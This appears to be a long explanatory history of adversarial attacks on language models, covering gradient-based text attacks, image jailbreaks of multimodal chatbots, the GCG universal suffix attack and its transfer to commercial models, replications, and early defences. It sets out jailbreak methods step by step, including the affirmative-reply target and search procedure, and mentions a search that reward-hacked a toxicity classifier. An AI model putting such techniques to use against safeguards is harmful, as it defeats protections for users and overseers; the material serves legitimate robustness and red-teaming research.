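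Gleave and McLean considered robustness research well staffed and only modestly promising. They gave a 20% chance that someone would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms the world economy, 45% that it would happen afterwards and 35% that it never would. By "solve" they meant only that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They preferred *fault-tolerant* alignment, which assumes that some helpers will fail. A developer could use several different kinds of helper and keep the main system from querying any that its training does not require. The developer could also periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the latest overseer, so that the overseer would not have to resist every attack the first time.

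### How common the dismissal was

Nobody appears to have surveyed safety researchers on this question before 2023. Gleave and McLean knew the community well, but they named no one who held the view they described as "often assumed". They also wrote in a footnote that researchers focused on existential risk had given robustness "comparatively little attention". Forum comments show how some people dismissed robustness research, but commenters are self-selected, so it is unclear how many readers agreed with them.

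Published work suggests that AI safety researchers were divided over robustness research. Between 2016 and 2022, Christiano, Schulman, Steinhardt and Hendrycks all co-authored papers that treated adversarial examples as a safety problem, and Redwood built a project around adversarial training. Dismissal is easiest to document for papers on tiny changes to images, where even people who favoured robustness research shared some of the doubts.

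## From fooling text classifiers to testing aligned chatbots (2017 to June 2023)

Redwood's rewriting tool used gradients to suggest replacement words and left the choice to a person. Fully automated attacks are harder to build for text than for images, because a pixel's brightness can change slightly, while a token can only be replaced with a different token. An attacker who has the weights can compute how the loss depends on the numbers in a token's embedding and change those numbers slightly in the direction that helps the attack, as with pixels. But the result almost never matches any token's embedding, so nobody can type it.

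In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (natural-language processing), Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried simply rounding to the nearest token and found that it converged more slowly than the method described below.

Text also has no good counterpart to the limit ε, because an edit to only a few words or characters may greatly change what a sentence means. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) pointed out that adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

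### Searching over tokens

The first workaround uses the gradient without taking a step. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads news reports character by character and sorts them into four topics. The classifier receives each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, all of them 0 except for a single 1. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one entry to another, so the loss changes by approximately

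∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

One forward and one backward pass through the network give these derivatives for every character at every position, so the attacker can rank all possible swaps at once. Testing each swap separately would take 14,000 forward passes for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70. To find several changes that work well together, HotFlip uses a *beam search*, which keeps the ten most promising partial solutions at each stage.

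The attacker could change at most 10% of the characters. For more than 90% of the reports, this was enough to make the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. Changing one letter in the word "mood" made the classifier move a report about Soweto's hundredth birthday from "World" to "Sci/Tech". People sorted the altered reports almost as accurately as the originals. Fooling a classifier by swapping whole words was much harder, because Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only close synonyms to preserve the sentence's meaning. They found swaps that worked for 41 film reviews, 2% of those their word-level classifier had got right.

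Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the original text alone and adding tokens before or after it. They also looked for one sequence that would work on any text, which they called a *universal trigger*. It is the counterpart of a universal perturbation for pictures:

minimise over triggers s the average, over texts t, of L(ỹ, f(s; t))

Here f is the model, (s; t) is the trigger s followed by the text t, and ỹ is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The search starts from a trigger such as "the the the", averages HotFlip's estimate over a batch of texts, and replaces tokens until the loss stops falling. Three unrelated words cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word made a model label 99.43% of the valid inferences as contradictions. No other word in the training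 data had a stronger statistical link to the label "contradiction", so the model had learned a shortcut.

The same paper attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues a text instead of labelling it. The team wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made such statements likely. With this trigger, 63 of 100 continuations were explicitly racist. The rate was 58% on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, which the search had not used. The trigger was already a universal string that transferred between language models, but nobody had trained GPT-2 to refuse anything, so there was no safeguard to overcome.

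In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the trigger search to find tokens that make the *right* answer more likely. They wanted to find out what a model had learned before any fine-tuning. At each position, the program uses the gradient to shortlist candidate tokens, runs the model on each one, and keeps the best. With these tokens, the model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote themselves. The best prompt was a string of unrelated words, so a language model can evidently respond better to text that means nothing to people than to a sensible instruction.

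Guo and colleagues took a different route with a method called GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), which postpones the choice of tokens until the end. For each position it stores a probability πⱼ for every token j in the vocabulary. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings e(j),

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

and this average varies smoothly with the probabilities, so ordinary gradient descent works. Random noise during the search pushes each average towards a single token, and two penalties discourage unnatural wording and changes of meaning. The attacker finally draws real tokens from the probabilities and checks whether they still fool the model, since some draws do not. On news topics GBDA lowered the accuracy of BERT, a widely used text model, from 95.1% to 2.5%. A leading attack that worked without gradients had left a BERT classifier with 10.6%.

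The last method in this series came from people who worked on AI safety. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, wanted to find rare failures before a company releases a model, and gave a system that wipes bank accounts as an example of a future failure. Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped write both lists of safety problems, was a co-author, and Erik Jones held a fellowship in "AI Existential Safety". Their algorithm, ARCA, searches for a prompt x and an output o together:

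maximise φ(x, o) + λ · log p(o | x)

The score φ measures the target behaviour, such as a harmless prompt with a toxic continuation. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards outputs that the model is likely to give after x. ARCA goes through the positions, changing one token at a time. HotFlip uses the gradient at the current token, which poorly predicts the effect of switching to a token with a very different embedding. ARCA instead averages the gradients at several random tokens, then computes the exact score for the best candidates.

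Jones and colleagues first included a neural toxicity classifier in the objective φ, but the search returned text that fooled the classifier without showing the behaviour they wanted, a kind of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016. Jones's team then replaced the classifier with a simpler score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens.

They also fixed an output in advance and searched for a prompt that would make GPT-2 produce it. For toxic comments three tokens long, every method failed more often than it succeeded. Some comments may have been impossible to produce with any prompt, so the team also calculated success rates for only the comments that at least one run had produced. Among those, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. This compared the three methods fairly, but it could not show how often a working prompt existed and all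 three missed it.

### Jailbreaks without a systematic test

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its users soon found prompts that got around its refusals. They asked it to play a role, distracted it with another task or exploited conflicts between its training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. In one early jailbreak, the user claimed to be a researcher who needed examples of what a language model should never say. People wrote these prompts by hand and shared them on social media.

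The hand-written prompts showed that refusal training could fail, but they were a poor measure of how badly it failed. When such a prompt stops working, the developer may have fixed the weakness or only blocked that wording. The result also depends on how inventive the prompt's writer is. In the slides for a later talk, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, Carlini listed "the science" and "the adversary" as missing from this work.

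Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried to supply both in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (June 2023). They used *adversarial alignment* to mean the extent to which an aligned model stays aligned when a user constructs worst-case inputs. They distinguished studying such inputs to stop real attackers, such as malware writers, from studying them to learn how a system behaves at its worst, even if no attacker exists. For example, an engineer may want to know how a self-driving car handles the most confusing road scene possible without expecting anyone to create that scene.

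The paper focused mainly on worst-case behaviour. It cited alignment researchers who think that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival, and noted that if they are right, even one successful attack would be devastating. The team did not limit how strange the input could look, so Gilmer and colleagues' complaint about image research did not apply.

They did restrict where the attacker could write. A chat application joins the user's messages and the model's replies into one long text, with special markers between them. The user controls only their own messages. After the user's last message, the application adds a marker that opens the model's turn, so the attacker never controls the tokens immediately before the reply. Jones and colleagues had let the attacker control those tokens, which makes an attack easier.

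The attack also needed a goal that a computer could check. The team chose toxic language and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a chosen toxic word or phrase anywhere. Searching for such a reply directly would be slow. The attacker would have to let the model write the whole reply, one token at a time, and carry the gradient back through every step. So they targeted only a short harmful opening t = t₁…tₙ and looked for an input x that maximises

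log p(t | x) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Since t is known in advance, a single forward pass gives every term. The team found that a model that starts writing harmful text usually continues without further help from the attacker.

### Existing text attacks on three models

The first experiment tested ARCA and GBDA on GPT-2, on Meta's model LLaMA, and on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Each test began with a harmless conversation from a public dataset and a toxic target of one to three tokens. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens, either before the user's question or after it, closer to the reply. The table gives the share of tests in which the model produced the target.

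| Model | ARCA, before the question | GBDA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

With the tokens after the question, ARCA succeeded on 84% of the GPT-2 tests and only 8% of the Vicuna tests. This gap doesn't prove that alignment training protects a model, because something other than alignment can evidently defeat the attack. With the tokens before the question, ARCA succeeded on LLaMA only 2% of the time, even less often than on Vicuna, though LLaMA had no alignment training.

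The scoring was also crude. In one test, Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was joking and offered polite help. The word search still counted this as a successful attack. The team found fewer than ten such cases among the outputs they read. Such errors inflate the attacks' success rates, so they cannot explain the low numbers for Vicuna.

### Test cases with a known solution

Those low numbers could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would have worked. Image researchers had faced the same ambiguity whenever a new defence survived an old attack. In 2022, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, had proposed resolving it by testing the attack on problems known to have a solution.

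For text, brute force can supply such problems. Carlini and colleagues built them on GPT-2 as follows:

1. Take a short piece of text p from Wikipedia, for example one that ends in "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of p, up to a million of them, and record which token GPT-2 produces next each time.
3. Keep the cases in which the next token is nearly always the same but very occasionally different. After "Barack" it is almost always "Obama". If the text in front is "The first name [", however, GPT-2 is likely to close the bracket.
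4. Make the rare token the target, and ask the attack to find any sequence that produces it.

The brute-force search has already found a solution, so at least one exists, but the attack may find a different one. The team chose targets that about one sequence in a million produces, and let the attacker control between 2 and 20 tokens. They then repeated the tests with more tokens, so that an attack on a ten-token problem could use 20, 50 or 100.

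| Tokens the attack could use | Tests solved by ARCA | Tests solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as in the original problem | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed nearly nine in ten known solutions on GPT-2, and still missed about seven in ten when it had ten times the space. Random guessing had found solutions that the gradient search missed, which was one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed for image attacks in 2018. Because ARCA missed so many known solutions, its failure on Vicuna was evidence of a weak attack, and Vicuna's robustness remained unknown.

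ARCA did much worse here than in the first experiment, on the same model, partly because the tests are hard by design. The target is very rare, and the fixed text p stands between the attacker's tokens and the output. Carlini and colleagues stressed that ARCA and GBDA largely succeed at the tasks they were designed for. The test is also limited because brute force took too much compute for larger models and the targets were harmless tokens. The team argued that GPT-2 is easier to attack than an aligned model, so a method that fails on GPT-2 is unlikely to do better on an aligned one. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether any input would make an aligned model produce harmful output.

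### Images as jailbreaks

The third experiment addressed that question by avoiding the problem of discrete text. Some language models also accept pictures. One network encodes the picture, and another part converts the result into the kind of embeddings the language model uses for tokens. These embeddings need not match any word. An attacker who changes the pixels can therefore change the language model's input in small steps, and the gradient runs from the reply back to the picture.

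Carlini and colleagues could now use projected gradient descent, the standard image attack. They started from a picture of random noise, aimed for a harmful opening as before and allowed up to 500 steps. GPT-4's image input and Google's Gemini were not publicly available, so they attacked three open models: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The attack succeeded every time on all three. MiniGPT-4 came in two versions, one with instruction tuning and one that its developers had also trained on human ratings of its answers. The extra training gave no measurable protection against this attack, which needed changes of average ℓ2 length 2.51 for the first version and 2.71 for the second, a difference far smaller than the variation within either group.

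LLaVA needed an average change of only 0.86. The team called it ten times as vulnerable as the others, though their own averages differed by a factor of roughly three to five. They could not explain why LLaVA was more vulnerable.

The effect went beyond single toxic words. MiniGPT-4 normally answered a request for a "vile letter" to a neighbour with a polite complaint about noise, but with an adversarial picture it wrote a stream of abuse. It also answered a question it had previously refused, about how to get away with murder. The advice was poor, which the team attributed to the model's limited ability.

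In the same month, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) reported a similar attack in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*. Carlini's team had wanted to know whether harmful inputs exist and gave each attack its own target, whereas Qi's team wanted one picture that would work for many requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences and adjusted the picture until the model was likely to produce them. The picture also made the model much more willing to answer requests unrelated to those sentences, even requests for instructions for murder. In one version, the picture was a photograph of a panda in which no pixel value had changed by more than 16/255. The attack worked on three models, and pictures made for one of them also had some effect on the others.

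Qi and colleagues explained this by comparing it to *prompt tuning*, in which a developer adapts a model to a new task by optimising its input instead of its weights. A few examples are often enough. Here the task was to behave like a model without refusal training, and the 66 sentences were the examples.

They also ran the attack with text, using AutoPrompt's search and 32 tokens, as many as a picture takes up in MiniGPT-4. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack for the same number of iterations. Text also offers far fewer possibilities, by their count 10¹²⁸ for 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, compared with about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ for a small colour picture.

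### The conjecture about text

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search over text would make aligned models produce harmful output, as the image attacks had. Those attacks had shown that some embeddings lead an aligned model to harmful replies, and the known-solution test had shown that existing text attacks miss inputs that work. Neither result proves the conjecture, as the team acknowledged. The harmful embeddings might all lie between the embeddings of words, where no typed text can reach them, and Qi's count shows that the space of text is much smaller than the space of images. The GCG attack confirmed the conjecture a month later.

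The June experiments used white-box attacks on small open models and checked the outputs against a list of rude words. Given these limits, the team expected the paper to do little immediate harm. Anyone who could download Vicuna could also download the unaligned model it was built from, and hand-written jailbreaks already worked on the large commercial chatbots. The team presented better attacks as a way to evaluate defences, and asked that any new text attack at least pass their tests with known solutions before researchers rely on it.

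## The universal suffix attack of July 2023

A month later, a team that included Carlini and Milad Nasr, who had both worked on the June paper, published a text attack that worked. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), that builds a short string of tokens, called a *suffix*, for a user to add to the end of a request. The suffixes made Vicuna and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer requests they normally refuse. Some suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the team could not see.

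The team said that each part of the attack had appeared before in a similar form. They attributed its success to combining a well-chosen target, a slightly better search, and optimisation over many requests and models at once.

### The target

As in June, the attacker may write only inside the user's message, and the request itself stays unchanged. Zou and colleagues aimed for a reply that opens by agreeing and repeating the request, and they again counted on the model to continue from there. Aiming for one particular harmful answer would have had two drawbacks. A request has many possible answers, so the chosen one may be unlikely, and an answer to one request is no use for another.

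Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse all questions about lighthouses, and a user asks it to describe one. The target is then "Sure, here is a description of a lighthouse". If r is the request, s the suffix and t₁…tₙ the tokens of the target, the loss is

L(r, s) = −log p(t₁…tₙ | r, s)

Apart from the minus sign, this is the June objective, again a sum of one term per token. If each word and the comma count as one token, the target has nine tokens. Suppose that without a suffix the chatbot gives "Sure" a probability of 0.0001, because it nearly always refuses, and gives each of the other eight tokens a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. The loss is then 9.2 for the first token and 0.8 for the rest, or about 10. A suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 1.5, and the chatbot then writes the whole target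 about one time in five.

The June image attacks often needed to target only the first token of the model's reply. With text, targeting only that token allows an easy but useless solution. Zou and colleagues pointed out that a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. Such a suffix scores badly when the target reply has to repeat the request.

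### One step of the search

The suffix has 20 tokens and starts as arbitrary filler, such as a row of exclamation marks. Vicuna and Llama 2 have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 ways to replace a single token. An attacker who ran the model on all of them would know exactly which swap is best, but this would take far too long. GCG narrows them down:

1. As in HotFlip, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient, which provides a rough estimate of the change in the loss for each of the 640,000 swaps.
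2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the largest estimated fall in the loss. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and computes the exact loss.
4. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

The team ran 500 steps, a total of 256,000 exact tests, to build a suffix for one request and one model. Testing every possible swap at every step would have taken 320 million tests.

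The exact tests are necessary because the estimates can be wrong. In the lighthouse example, the gradient might predict that a new token at position 7 will lower the loss by 2, when the swap actually raises it. A swap at position 15 with a smaller predicted drop might lower the loss instead. Because the software draws the 512 candidates at random, it can also miss the best swap on the shortlist, and two runs that differ only in their random numbers can end with quite different suffixes. The published algorithm adopts the best of the 512 even when its loss is higher than that of the current suffix.

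AutoPrompt, the 2020 method, is almost the same as GCG, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. GCG compares swaps at all 20 positions in each step. With shortlists of 256 tokens, this gives GCG 5,120 swaps to choose from, compared with AutoPrompt's 256. In its comparison, the team ran the model equally often for both methods, so GCG's advantage did not come from extra computation.

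### One suffix for many requests

To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for many requests and several models:

minimise over s the sum, over models m and requests rⱼ, of Lₘ(rⱼ, s)

The attack used 25 requests, each with its own target opening, and added the same suffix to all of them. The software scales each request's gradient so that no single request dominates the sum, and adds up the gradients to make the shortlists. It then adds up the exact losses and picks the candidate with the lowest total.

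The team got better results by adding the requests one at a time than by starting with all 25. The search begins with one request and adds another only when the suffix works on all the current ones. In the lighthouse example, a suffix might at first exploit some detail in the wording of "describe a lighthouse". It would then fail on a question about who builds lighthouses, and the search would have to find tokens that work for both.

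This makes each step take more computation. With 25 requests and two models, every candidate needs 50 runs, so a step takes up to 25,600 runs. The models must also divide text into the same tokens, or their gradients cannot be added together. The two versions of Vicuna, with 7 and 13 billion weights, use the same tokens. The finished suffix is ordinary text, however, so a user can paste it into any chatbot.

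### Results on open models

The team built a benchmark called AdvBench with two lists of 500 items. The *harmful strings* are 3 to 44 tokens long, and the attack succeeds only if the model writes the exact string. The *harmful behaviours* are instructions, and the attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to follow them, which a person sometimes has to judge. A version of Vicuna without safety training generated both lists from examples the team had written.

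They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, GBDA and PEZ, a 2023 method that adjusts embeddings and repeatedly rounds them to real tokens. Each method had 20 tokens and 500 steps. The table's first two columns of figures give the success rate when the attacker built a separate suffix or prompt for each of 100 items. The last two give the success rate of a single suffix built on 25 behaviours, tested on those 25 and on 100 new ones.

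| Model and method | Exact strings | Single behaviours | The 25 behaviours | 100 new behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, GBDA | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B, PEZ | 0% | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG | 88% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PEZ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 36% | 35% |
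| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG | 57% | 56% | 88% | 84% |

These results confirmed the June conjecture for two aligned models. On Vicuna, success on new behaviours depended little on the new search, since AutoPrompt did as well as GCG when it used the new target and the same procedure for multiple requests. Considering all positions at once mattered for the harder tasks. GCG succeeded on 88% of exact strings on Vicuna, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt, and on 84% of new behaviours on Llama 2, compared with 35%.

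The exact-string rates are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve, since the search may have missed prompts that work.

Oddly, a suffix shared by 25 behaviours had a higher success rate on Llama 2 than suffixes built for individual behaviours, 88% against 56%. But the 88% comes from a single suffix, and later tests found that results on this model varied widely from one search to the next.

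### Transfer to commercial chatbots

Zou and colleagues then tested suffixes from open models on five commercial ones. They built two suffixes on the two Vicuna models, using a different random seed for each, and a third on those models plus two versions of Guanaco, another open chatbot. They also joined the three into one long suffix. The table shows success rates on 388 behaviours not used in the search.

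| What the user sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request, asking for a reply that starts with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
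| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the above suffixes (the *ensemble*) | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The second row shows that asking for an affirmative opening does not alone explain the effect. In the last row, the attacker gets several attempts, and a behaviour counts as a success if any suffix works. That suits a real attacker, who can try again, but it overstates the reliability of any single suffix. The criterion for PaLM 2, a Google model, was even looser. Because its answers varied from run to run, the team took eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any complied.

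Joining the three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to parse the message and returned a request for clarification. As optimisation reduced the loss on the open models, transfer to the commercial ones improved for the first half of a run and then declined, which the team interpreted as overfitting to the open models.

One author spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5 and got nearly all of them to work. In one example, Claude 2 complied after the user first set up a word game that replaced key terms in the request. The automatic attack could therefore be combined with manual prompting, and the 2.1% success rate for Claude 2 does not measure what a determined person could do.

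Some of the suffixes, though not all, contained readable fragments that seemed to be instructions to restate the request and begin with "Sure", even though the search had started from filler and nothing in it favored readable text.

### Family resemblance between models

The attack failed more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and it almost always failed on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues warned that this did not necessarily show that newer models were becoming robust, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna was thus in some sense a *distilled* copy of ChatGPT, a model that has learned from another model's answers, and image researchers already knew that attacks transfer well between a model and its copies. This relationship could explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5, while the low rate on Claude 2 could mean only that the team had no similar copy of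 Claude. They proposed testing this by distilling Claude and GPT-4 and attacking the copies.

The Vicuna suffixes also worked on PaLM 2 nearly a third of the time, so Vicuna's resemblance to ChatGPT cannot fully explain why they transferred. Optimizing the suffixes on Guanaco as well raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Zou and colleagues thought that models trained on similar text might share some weaknesses.

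Later researchers ran close versions of the proposed test on open models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts of 33 kinds on 20 models. They measured how similar two models were by checking whether both represented the same prompts as close neighbours, using 10,000 harmless prompts. None of the 380 ordered pairs of models had high similarity and poor transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had good transfer.

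Angell and his co-authors then deliberately made pairs of models more similar. They trained a student model to imitate another model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in some of the student's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests, yet jailbreaks built on the student worked better on that model after the training than before. This is good evidence that distillation helps transfer, and it makes the Vicuna explanation plausible, but it does not show how much of the 86.6% on GPT-3.5 came from distillation.

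Image jailbreaks also transfer poorly between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) attacked more than 40 open models that accept images. Each adversarial image worked on the model it was built for, across many different requests. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but failed on every other model, including ones that shared a language model or an image encoder with those attacked.

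Image attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data, an image built to attack one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The attacked model scored about 87.5%. An image built to attack eight such models at once transferred almost completely to a ninth. But changing the sequence of training stages prevented transfer, even between models with the same starting weights.

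Schaeffer and colleagues made a serious effort to find transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed, though they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. Their result is surprising because altered pictures had transferred between image classifiers for a decade, and a text attack had seemed to transfer widely. It is also a reason not to treat transfer as a general property of adversarial examples. Qi's team had reported in June 2023 that their pictures affected other models, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the pictures made those models' output more toxic without fully jailbreaking them.

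### Replications and newer models

The word "universal" in the paper's title can mean that one suffix works on many requests or that it works on many models. The first claim has held up better. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on 13 open models and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies, as judged by a separate safety model. When a suffix worked against a model on the 25 requests used to find it, it usually worked on new requests too, even in quite different domains.

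Transfer between models was poor and inconsistent, and depended heavily on how developers had trained the target to refuse. Suffixes transferred fairly often to models trained only on example answers, such as Vicuna, but almost never to models that had also gone through *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on judgements about which of two answers is better. This second group included Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, and even attacking these models directly was difficult. After 24 hours of searching on the larger Llama 2 model, two of three suffixes failed on every request.

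Ordinary safety tests did not detect this difference. DistilLlama2-7B gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests on five benchmarks, compared with 1.0% for Starling-7B-β, which had gone through preference optimisation. Yet GCG broke DistilLlama2-7B within a few steps and made little progress against Starling-7B-β. Redwood's classifiers had shown the same gap between average and worst-case performance.

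DistilLlama2-7B also complicates the argument about distillation. It is a distilled version of Llama 2, and Meade's team used it as one of their 21 sources of suffixes, yet even the best source gave almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Similarity between models may make transfer more likely, but it is not enough when the target is hard to attack.

Meade and colleagues repeated some of the original experiments and got similar results for Vicuna and for transfer to other open models. Their results for Llama 2 differed more from the originals and varied widely among three suffixes. They did not dispute that the original experiments were sound.

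Other measurements of Llama 2 vary just as much. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published success rates for GCG on Llama-2-7B of 88% (in the original paper), 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%, and attributes the spread to the randomness of the search. Part of the spread may come from differences in the behaviours tested, since the 88% is for the 25 behaviours that Zou and colleagues had used to build the suffix. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested several models on another benchmark, using the same stricter judge for all of them. Suffixes that GCG had optimised on multiple models succeeded on 15.9% of test behaviours for Llama 2, but on 74.5% for Starling, 78.1% for OpenChat and 84.1% for Mistral.

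The result for Starling conflicts with the view that preference optimisation protects a model, because Meade's team had found the Starling models hard to attack. Their setup may explain some of the difference, since they gave Starling the system message written for Llama 2, a long instruction to be safe. Llama 2 resisted attack in both studies, so that finding is firmer.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that suffixes transferred unevenly between requests even within a single model. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, or 10,000 per model. Many suffixes worked on some requests, while hardly any worked on others. Some suffixes failed on the request they had been built for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two requests was a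 poor predictor of whether a suffix would transfer from one to the other.

Suffixes built on Llama 3.2, the more resistant of the two models, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2. If this holds more widely, suffixes built on an easy target such as Vicuna are a weak test of a well-defended chatbot, which is another reason to interpret the figure for Claude 2 cautiously.

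GCG seems to do worse on some newer models. Tan, Li and colleagues ran it directly on three open models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), using GPT-4o to judge the replies. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests against a Qwen model with half a billion weights, 39.9% against a Llama model with one billion, and 4.0% against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion. It also succeeded on 12.3% of requests for harmful code against GPT-OSS-20B.

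Tan's team at Hydrox AI concluded that larger models are harder to attack. The three models also differ in developer and safety training, so size may not be the cause. The search was also small, testing 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, less than a tenth of the original total, and a weak search can make any model look robust. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) states that the latest models have better defences against these suffixes, but gives no measurements.

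The choice of judge also changes the results. Many GCG studies count a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", but such a reply can still be useless to an attacker. By the refusal-phrase test, Tan and colleagues' attack on the small Qwen model succeeded 93.3% of the time, about 31 points more than when GPT-4o judged the replies. Meade and colleagues also criticised this kind of judge and the many near-duplicate requests in AdvBench.

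GCG has remained in use despite these problems, and *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still calls it "a standard benchmark for LLM safety". Readers can learn little from its reported success rates without knowing the model, the judge and the size of the search.

### Disclosure, reception and doubts about repair

Before publication, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected the particular suffixes in the paper to stop working soon, but did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying problem. They released their code, arguing that the techniques were simple, that any dedicated team would have found them, and that people were already sharing hand-written jailbreaks. They thought the added harm was small but would grow as companies let language models act on their own.

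The attack renewed attention to the image research within AI safety. The tenth issue of the *ML Safety Newsletter*, from the Center for AI Safety, said that language-model developers would now have to contend with adversarial attacks, as computer-vision developers had for a decade. It added that, after several thousand papers, simple attacks could still fool the most robust image classifiers. It also warned that researchers have an incentive to test their own defences with weak attacks. The Center had ties to the research, since Zou and Wang were both affiliated with it and it had supplied computing power for the experiments. But the newsletter had been recommending work on adversarial training since 2021, and it now had an example involving chatbots that people were using.

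Zou and colleagues wrote that the best defences for image classifiers had seldom reached practical use because they were slow, reduced accuracy on normal pictures and covered only narrow kinds of attack. If the same happened with language models, they argued, it might be a mistake to train a model that can produce harmful content and then try to "repair" it with refusal training. They suggested looking for "wholesale alternatives", possibly including changes to pre-training, but did not propose a specific one.

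Adversarial training against GCG was the obvious defense to try. "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" left open whether it would stop a slightly longer search, whether the model would remain as capable, and whether more of the usual alignment training might already solve part of the problem.

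## Old defences and old evaluation mistakes on language models (2023 to 2026)

Within two months of the GCG paper, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested the standard image defences against GCG's suffixes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) covered detecting attacked prompts, rewriting prompts before the model reads them, and adversarial training.

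They began by changing the threat model. Nobody inspects what a chatbot user types, so they saw little point in limiting how much of the prompt an attacker may change. Instead, they limited the attacker's computation to the 513,000 model runs that Zou's team had used to attack two models. GCG already takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier. A defence that increases this further could therefore stop a realistic attacker, even if someone with more computing power could still beat it.

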